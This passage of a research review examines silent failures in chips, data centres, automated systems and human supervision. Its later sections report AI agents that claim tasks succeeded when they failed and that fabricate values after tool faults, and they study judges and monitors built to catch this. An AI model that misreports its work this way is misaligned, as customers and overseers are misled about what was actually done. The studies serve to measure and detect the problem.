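Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million prove defective over their lifetime, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Meta's figure is also about 1,000 per million. Both figures are probably too low, since no test finds every faulty chip.

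Faulty processors make errors fairly often. In Google's tests, processors known to be faulty gave wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. A fleet of 100,000 processors would have roughly 100 faulty ones, which at that rate would produce about two wrong results a day.

Testing machines before use catches few of the defects. On one Google server platform, a few days of tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found another 29%, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside the applications found the remaining 10%.

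The most recent large study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 faulty graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models, all from ByteDance's data centres. Standard stress tests there had missed more than 60% of defective devices. The errors depended heavily on the data. When engineers replayed the computation that had first exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time, while one failed in only 0.000001% of replays. Error-correcting memory did not help because the errors arose in the calculation itself.

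These errors also look like software bugs, so engineers usually suspect the code first and can spend days or weeks on it before they consider the hardware. ByteDance engineers restarted one training job ten times from the same saved state. In six runs the training error suddenly jumped, at different points each time, whereas a software bug would normally have appeared at a consistent point.

The two companies disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that emerge early in a chip's life, and do not expect old age to be the cause. Zheng and colleagues infer gradual wear, because they found only 25% of their cases before deployment and 40% around a year after it. But a defect that almost never causes errors could have been present from the start and been found only later. Their observation that error rates usually rise after the first errors is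 better evidence for wear. On either explanation, testing a chip once on delivery is not enough.

ByteDance now has two groups of machines repeat the same calculation and compares the results bit by bit, much as Schneider proposed. The method has resolved 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. But it starts only after a person or a system has noticed an anomaly, so it speeds up the search for a suspected fault and can't reveal one that nobody suspects.

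### Gray failure in data centres

A gray failure is a partial failure that the monitor misses, as with the Azure virtual machines that lost their network connection. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server with a faulty processor core that still answers every health check. Programs on it run extremely slowly, but the infrastructure registers no fault.

Spare equipment can make gray failures worse. If a network switch crashes, the network sends data by another route. If it only drops some packets at random, it usually stays in use. Huang and colleagues consider a request that needs replies from *m* servers, each through one of *n* switches. The chance that the request passes through a particular faulty switch is

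1 − ((*n* − 1) / *n*)^*m*

With 20 servers and four switches, this is 99.7%. With eight switches it is still 93%. If each switch has a 1% chance of dropping packets, doubling the number of switches raises the share of requests at risk from about 4% to about 7%.

Automatic repair can also spread the damage. In one Azure incident, the system suppressed a small fault until it became a large one, as the 747's autopilot had. A storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned data to servers. The software kept sending data, and the server crashed and restarted, which freed no space. After several such cycles, a failure detector removed the server. Its load then pushed other servers into the same condition in a cascade.

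Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, but they rely on experience and give no count. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides figures for a much smaller system, a personal assistant built on AI agents. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while most automated tests and health checks reported nothing wrong. Sixty-seven of those checks were themselves broken. They had been executing empty commands for months, which gave the same result as a working check that found no fault.

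In one incident, an error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report about a "crisis" at the platform Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". It differs from an ordinary gray failure, in which the monitor lacks a signal, because the user received a false one. The evidence comes from a single system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant's help, and it leaves out any undiscovered failures.

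### Continual feedback and too many alarms

Norman proposes that machines report on their condition continually, much as an experienced crew chats about the flight. But Norman warns against the easiest way to do this, giving every instrument an alarm with its own threshold, because such alarms become numerous and unreliable. Norman admits that nobody yet knew how to provide the right kind of feedback.

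The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports this warning. The ship's depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port the crew set it to zero because it would otherwise have sounded constantly, and on this voyage nobody set it back. If it had been set to 3 metres, it might have alerted the officers as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

Continual, unobtrusive feedback is harder to defend as a remedy in the ship's case. The letters "DR" were visible for the whole voyage and the officers understood what they meant, yet none reported seeing them before the grounding. The NTSB therefore recommended critical alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them. That suits a rare event, but the ship's GPS had often lost its signal for a few minutes at a time before the company moved the antenna. A persistent alarm would have interrupted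 the crew each time, and frequent false alarms cause problems of their own.

The aviation cases support the same conclusion. An autopilot physically moves the pilots' controls, so the turned wheel was also feedback, but in the fuel-leak case the captain noticed it only after the second officer mentioned the fuel gauge. When Norman later took part in an informal simulator rerun of that flight, the second officer missed the wheel's position again, despite having read the accident report. The NTSB and Norman both accept that the information was available in the China Airlines dive, but the NTSB cites the dive as a case of pilots failing to monitor their instruments, while Norman blames the way the aircraft presented the information.

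More useful feedback would report changes that matter, such as an autopilot using far more of its authority than it did an hour earlier. The first officer in Norman's thought experiment reports this kind of change. Norman thought that any competent programmer could write such a monitor for a known problem, like a leaking tank. It is harder to monitor for faults that no one has anticipated.

Even well-designed feedback can only pass on information the machine has. The autopilot's commands showed how hard it was correcting, and the GPS receiver had registered the loss of its satellites. A faulty processor that returns 0 has no record of its mistake, so further reports from it would be no more reliable than the first. To expose that kind of error, the output must be compared with a source that does not share the fault. The Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty could have provided such a comparison.

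## Why human supervisors miss silent failures

Supervisors often miss a failure even when the evidence is available to them, as happened on the Royal Majesty. This is partly because of the kind of work that automation leaves them.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described supervisory work in industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system, but the operators keep the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

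People are poor at monitoring for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can detect rare faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing their values.

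Monitoring is even harder when a computer is given the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, so they miss silent failures, which produce results that do seem acceptable.

Practised operators can move a process to a new level with few actions, but someone who has only monitored it for years may have lost that skill. If they overshoot after taking over and have to correct, they may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

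Operators in 1983 had mostly learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault, as the 747's autopilot did, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The paper's argument rests on engineering experience and a few studies, and later experiments tested parts of it.

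### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

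After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to do. People who delegate work to an AI agent normally do have something else to do, since they usually delegate to free time for other work.

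*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports a similar experiment. People detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they watched for them themselves, but less than 40% when they supervised an automated monitor. Pilots supervising the monitor detected less than 60%, so professional experience seems to have reduced the problem without removing it.

People pay measurably less attention to a task when it is automated. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they had automation than when they worked by hand. In one flight-simulator study, pilots with more automation and nothing to do were more likely to think about things unrelated to the flight.

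Experiments disagree on whether manual control helps people detect failures. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator without any outside visibility. They detected every failure on axes under automatic control but missed some on the axis they were steering by hand. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite in simpler tracking tasks, where people detected failures faster and more accurately when they had control. Rouse proposed an explanation that fits both results. He suggested that doing a task by hand helps if it provides clues about the failure and leaves enough spare attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work.

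### How a better system can let more errors through

Gawron also reports an experiment in which people detected a smaller share of an automated system's failures as the system became more reliable. If that share falls far enough, making the system more reliable can increase the number of failures that nobody catches. The figures below are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Older system | Newer system |
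|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share that people catch | 80% | 40% |
| Failures caught | 40 | 8 |
| Failures missed | 10 (1.0%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The newer system fails less than half as often as the older one, but people miss more of its failures. They would have to catch half of them for the newer system to match the older one. If a caught failure costs $20 and a missed one costs $5,000, the expected loss per task rises from about $51 with the older system to about $60 with the newer one.

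The supervisor, who would see 8 failures in every 1,000 tasks instead of 40, might conclude that the system needed even less checking.

The table shows that the effect is possible, but no experiment has established that detection falls from 80% to 40% when a system improves in this way. Detection fell by about as much in the engine-monitoring experiment, from 70% to under 40%, but that experiment compared manual monitoring with supervising an automated monitor, not an older automated system with a newer one.

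Supervisors may also catch a smaller share of errors, even when they pay as much attention as before, if the errors become harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI model on human approval makes its work look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss. The argument is about AI-written research, and the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect.

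### Missing advice and wrong advice

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways a decision aid can fail. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. A control group worked alone, while two other groups had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to the other.

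While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less demanding. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

This experiment is the most direct test of visible against silent failure, because both groups had the same task and the same run of good advice before an unexpected first failure. At that point, one group received no advice and the other received wrong advice. Earlier comparisons of missing and wrong advice had mixed up the type of error with how much people expected it. Participants who received no advice could see that they had to make the diagnosis themselves, but those who received wrong advice had no such signal, since the aid appeared to be working as before.

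Wrong advice both conceals the failure and suggests a particular wrong answer, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. That may not matter much in practice, because many silent failures do both. A booking confirmation for 4 September hides the mistake and gives the traveller a false belief about the trip. Participants could notice missing advice only because they expected to receive some, whereas people do not expect to hear an alarm that rarely sounds.

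Pilots showed a similar pattern in a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron reviews. During final approaches, the autopilot either stopped controlling the aircraft or slowly pushed it off course at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped (18%), but only 5 of the 216 in which it caused a drift (2%). Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light.

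### Silent steering failures

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) used a driving simulator to measure how quickly drivers responded to a failure and how much time they then had left. Twenty people supervised a car that steered itself around a bend at about 18 miles an hour. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering began to turn the car slightly too much or too little. No alarm sounded, so the driver had to notice the drift and pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

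The researchers varied the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. This time is the recovery window for a steering failure. It ranged from 2.2 seconds, when the car went straight on at the bend, to more than 19 seconds, when the drift was barely perceptible. Each driver did 192 trials covering 28 kinds of failure. In half of the trials they also did a memory task, counting certain letters in a stream of spoken letters.

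If *F* is the time to lane crossing when the failure begins and *T* is the time still left when the driver takes over, the average without the memory task was about

*T* = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F* seconds

When drivers had two seconds to take over, they did so after about 0.95 seconds on average, leaving 1.05 seconds. When they had five seconds, they took about 2.9, leaving 2.1. Slower failures were therefore safer, but drivers used up nearly two-thirds of the extra time before they responded.

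The memory task reduced the remaining time by about 0.1 seconds on average, made the first steering correction about 12% smaller, and probably made responses more variable. Even so, drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25%).

Mole and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the responses and used it to simulate how often other drivers would take over unsafely, meaning with less than half a second remaining. For a failure with a two-second window, the model predicts an unsafe takeover 1.3% of the time without the memory task and 4.4% with it. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a typical response, but it can make a slow one unsafe because slow responses are already close to the limit.

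About 61% of the predicted variation came from differences among the same driver's responses, and about 35% from differences between drivers. Selecting drivers who are quick on average would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

Mole and colleagues regard these predictions as a best case because the drivers were watching an empty road and met a failure in every trial, although the simulator lacked motion and engine noise, which might have helped them notice sooner. Research on takeovers in which the car gives a warning suggests that surprise slows drivers by about a second. When Mole and colleagues added one second to the half-second limit, the model predicted that more than 75% of failures would end outside the lane on typical rural-road and motorway bends, where the windows are 1.6 and 2.7 seconds. This figure is an extrapolation that depends on how well the model holds outside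 the experiment, but it shows how little spare time drivers have.

### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Wickens and several co-authors summarise the research on automation failures as a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. The name comes from a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall". The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine takes over. A display that marks nearby aircraft has a low degree, and a system that chooses and carries out an avoidance manoeuvre has a high one.

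*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a NASA talk (Wickens, 2021), describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Participants steered the arm by hand, steered it along a guidance line on the screen, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and then completed six trials without a fault. In the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot produced the best results in the normal trials and the worst in the seventh. The guidance line alone helped in the normal trials and did little harm in the seventh, presumably because the participants were still steering.

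Wickens and others found the same trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness (people's grasp of what is happening). Few of the studies used real operators in realistic settings. Wickens also concedes that the loss of situation awareness was small, and that its link with the degree of automation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

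Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness improved as automation increased. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

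Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the automation in this experiment never failed. A relief valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the computer system that helped crews with their procedures kept working, and such a system might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also question the measure of situation awareness, in which crews judged how important various readings were but did not report their current values. The experiment had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

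The point about the valve matters most for silent failures. A working aid helps a crew find a faulty valve, but a crew whose aid recommends the wrong step has to find the fault in the aid itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's result therefore counts against a general claim that automation dulls expert operators, but it is little evidence of whether those operators would catch the aid's mistakes. The reply doesn't show that they would miss them, either. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work in real settings and that laboratory studies can't settle it.

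### Professionals who check AI output

Medical experiments come closer to a real test of experts, because they often give professionals wrong advice on familiar tasks. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

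| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. The experienced radiologists' better judgement showed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even they rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Because the researchers had made up the AI product, the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and can't be used to estimate any real tool's error rate.

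Chatbots can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians worked through written cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial had 44 physicians and six cases, and the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice that one group saw. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot. Those with the flawed advice scored significantly lower than those with error-free advice, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

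Both groups had advice, so the difference could partly reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnosis study that also measured how accurate its 223 health professionals were without AI. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that level.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. This is a good reason to distrust the size of effects from online experiments. But it doesn't account for the mammography results, because those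 radiologists were doing a familiar job, though no patient depended on their answers.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly compared silent and visible failures in programming. The researchers gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the automated checks, or defective code that failed them. Every participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their actions, gaze and heart rate.

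Participants readily found defects when a check failed, but they often missed silent ones, and were often highly confident when they did. Many had checked the code, but in a generic way that could not have exposed the defect. Others produced evidence of the defect and misread it. A log of whether someone reviewed the agent's work would therefore include reviews that had no chance of finding the defect.

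Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some realised only after something went visibly wrong that they had stopped checking the AI's work. One said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Visible failures thus have a second benefit, since they can prompt people to check the rest of the work more closely. Each silent failure that passes for a success may instead lead people to check even less.

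### Remedies aimed at the supervisor

Telling people to be careful is not enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The trial with AI-trained physicians is consistent with this, but it had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

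*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations of an AI's answer increased over-reliance, and others in which explanations reduced it by making the answer easier to check than the problem was to solve alone. A persuasive account of why the answer is right doesn't make it easier to check.

The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The effect of extra work fits Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model of how workers decide whether to check. Making an answer as easy to reject as to accept may therefore be a simple improvement.

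Keeping people involved in the reasoning has shown some benefit. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. One made them enter the relevant values, and the other produced the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. Their approach was also less structured once the researchers removed the support.

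Displays that show the data behind a recommendation can help people catch bad advice while still using the automation. In an air traffic control experiment that Wickens presents, 48 people with experience in the field used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put two aircraft into conflict. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side. They coped much better with this first failure, and also did slightly better when the advice was right. The extra display worked because participants could see the second aircraft on it, but it would not have exposed an error in the altitude data itself.

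According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a machine's wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. But a person who decides every case first does much of the work they meant to delegate. The method takes less effort when only one part of the result needs an independent decision. For example, a traveller can write "9 April" in a calendar before reading the agent's confirmation, which takes a few seconds and gives them a date to check the confirmation against.

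## How AI agents report success when the task has failed

In an example from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a reservation. The agent ends the conversation by saying that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of either. The customer has no reason to call back and may notice the missing money only when a card statement arrives.

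The officers of the Royal Majesty could at least have compared the GPS with another receiver, but this customer can't see the database and must rely on the agent's message. The risk of delegating therefore depends heavily on how often such messages are false.

### Comparing the claim with the database

Researchers measure false success by letting an agent work in a simulated system and comparing its claims with the system's final state. Advani used results from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checks whether the database ends up in the state each task specifies.

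The 9,876 runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 runs the final state was wrong. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

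| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 (22%) | 895 (22%) | 442 (11%) |
| False successes, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False successes per 1,000 runs | about 98 | about 104 | about 4 |

The program marks a task as failed if any part of the final state is wrong. Some of these agents may therefore have issued the refund they mentioned but made a different mistake. The customer would still wrongly believe that everything was done.

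In telecom tasks, unlike airline and retail tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check the result. If an agent wrongly claims to have fixed a phone's connection, the customer may immediately reply that the phone still doesn't work. This would explain the low figure, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis. The telecom runs contain just 15 false successes, and the tasks differ from those in airline and retail in other ways too.

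False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30 to 35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because these are shares of failures, a model that rarely fails can have a high share and still mislead few customers. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to conclude that the action should have worked, without looking up whether it had.

Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, a test in which agents write programs to manage email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were marked "success". This figure excludes two agent designs that never recorded a failure, and the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all old by 2026. The result confirms that false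 success does not depend on conversational wording, but the percentage is a poor estimate of how often current agents report it.

Language models that control robots can also count failures as successes. In the simulated tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that had failures counted some of them as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 counted all of its trials as successes.

### Can another AI model spot a false success?

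Companies often have a second AI model, called a judge, read an agent's work and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on about 300 of the customer-service runs and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

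Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any judge, 0.64, when it read the conversation without the agent's last message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen. Two judges designed for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored at most 0.57.

Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated honest failures 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to have failed than failures with a confident last message. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still did badly after Advani removed the last message.

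Much simpler software did better. One classifier counted words and word pairs, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and learned from labelled examples which combinations went with false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, it scored 0.85, and a variant scored 0.83. A reviewer who checks the 10% of conversations that the variant ranks as most suspicious will find 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations checked will be false alarms.

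Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes with the same amount of reviewing, but that comparison exaggerates the gap between the classifier and the judge. The published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test cases were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, a reviewer who looks at a tenth of all cases can find at most about 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The AUROC scores don't depend on the proportion of false successes, so they are better evidence that the classifier outperformed the judge.

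The classifier's score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It learns how agents talk when they are wrong and doesn't check the database, so it could miss errors by an agent that changed its style.

Newer judges appear considerably better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unfaithful claims in programming agents' reports, given the records of the work behind them. When simply asked to look for such claims, the model found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. With instructions based on common types of false claim, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

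These results don't directly contradict Advani's, because Yang and colleagues used a much newer model, a different kind of work, and a task that required checking individual claims against a record. They also wrote both the instructions and the labels used as correct answers, which may have favoured their method. But Advani's result no longer supports a general claim that AI judges cannot detect false success.

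### How a tool fault becomes a confident answer

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales. It queries a table, but because of a fault, the tool returns only half the rows and no error message. The agent adds up those rows and reports total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure is $48,750.

This case comes from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), who built a small working computer environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks with known answers. In each run, they made one tool fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the answer, such as a second file with the same data. They graded the final answer as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

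Across 2,100 runs, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7% and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. Haiku recovered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek (63% against 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate may be a poor indicator of how it fails.

The type of fault made a large difference. The table shows five of the nine types, averaged over the four agents.

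| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents had the most trouble working around denied permissions, but they usually reported that these had stopped them. When they had only partial data, they were right more often, but they were also far more likely to be wrong without saying so. Partial data may therefore be worse for the person delegating the task, even though it causes fewer failures.

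#### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts the faulty data without flagging a problem or trying again, and bases its answer on them. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

Among lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated results in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This counts against another explanation for fabrication, that an agent tries a broken tool again and again and finally makes something up. It doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so the runs with few retries include most of the cases in which the agent had no error to react to.

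A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The smallest Llama model fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal, so a weak model may fabricate almost regardless of what it receives.

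"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these cases, since an agent that correctly adds up the rows it received has not invented anything. The word fits better when an agent gives a figure after a tool has refused access, though both answers look like successes to the reader.

The fault type also explains less than the paper's summary suggests. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication between runs, and the choice of model for about 4%. Most of the variation comes from other sources, such as the particular task or chance.

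#### Three attempts to reduce it

The first test removed the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Their rate of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. In Advani's Qwen runs, however, the reasoning mostly justified a conclusion the model had already reached.

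The second was an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and hardly affected correct answers. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when permission was refused, but did not reduce it when the data was partial.

The third and most effective approach was a monitor. After an error appears, a stronger AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, follows the agent's steps and can send it advice. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool's output, and recalculates simple totals, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The stronger model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. An answer that fails a check goes back to the agent, which can revise it once.

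With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Moving the checks into code was important because an earlier version, in which an AI model judged whether an answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because no error triggered it. The check on totals doesn't help either, since the agent's sum matches the rows it received. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the same weakness when it compared the GPS position with an estimate that had the same fault.

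### Eight weeks in a working system

Wu's record of one personal assistant shows how long its failures stayed hidden in ordinary use, which experiments with planted faults can't show. Wu also sorted the 22 incidents by how each error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script stopped working and nobody noticed for 7 days |
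| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a settings file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the user only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turned the error into false content | 4 | A weekly review failed, sent leftover headings as its text and recorded a success |
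| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

Only the false content is specific to systems that generate language, and even that didn't require an AI model in one of those four cases, the weekly review. The other kinds of failure could occur in any large collection of scheduled programs. An agent adds more ways to trigger them, as shown by a 13-hour outage in which each component worked as its designers intended. The assistant finished a task and wrote a completion note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It used the file as a notepad, but the software running it treated any text there as an instruction to answer with a short status code when nothing needed attention. Another program then removed the code from outgoing messages, so every reply the user received was empty.

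The false report of a crisis at Hugging Face also began with an ordinary fault. One program wrote its error messages to the same output stream as its results, and the next program read both as data. A change of a few characters sent the error messages to a separate stream, which kept them from reaching the AI model.

The incidents came to light in different ways. Running the software on the real machine exposed all the operating-system problems. Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that no alarm followed. The failed backups took weeks to explain, because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and their empty output suggested that nothing was wrong. The cause was finally found in the operating system's log.

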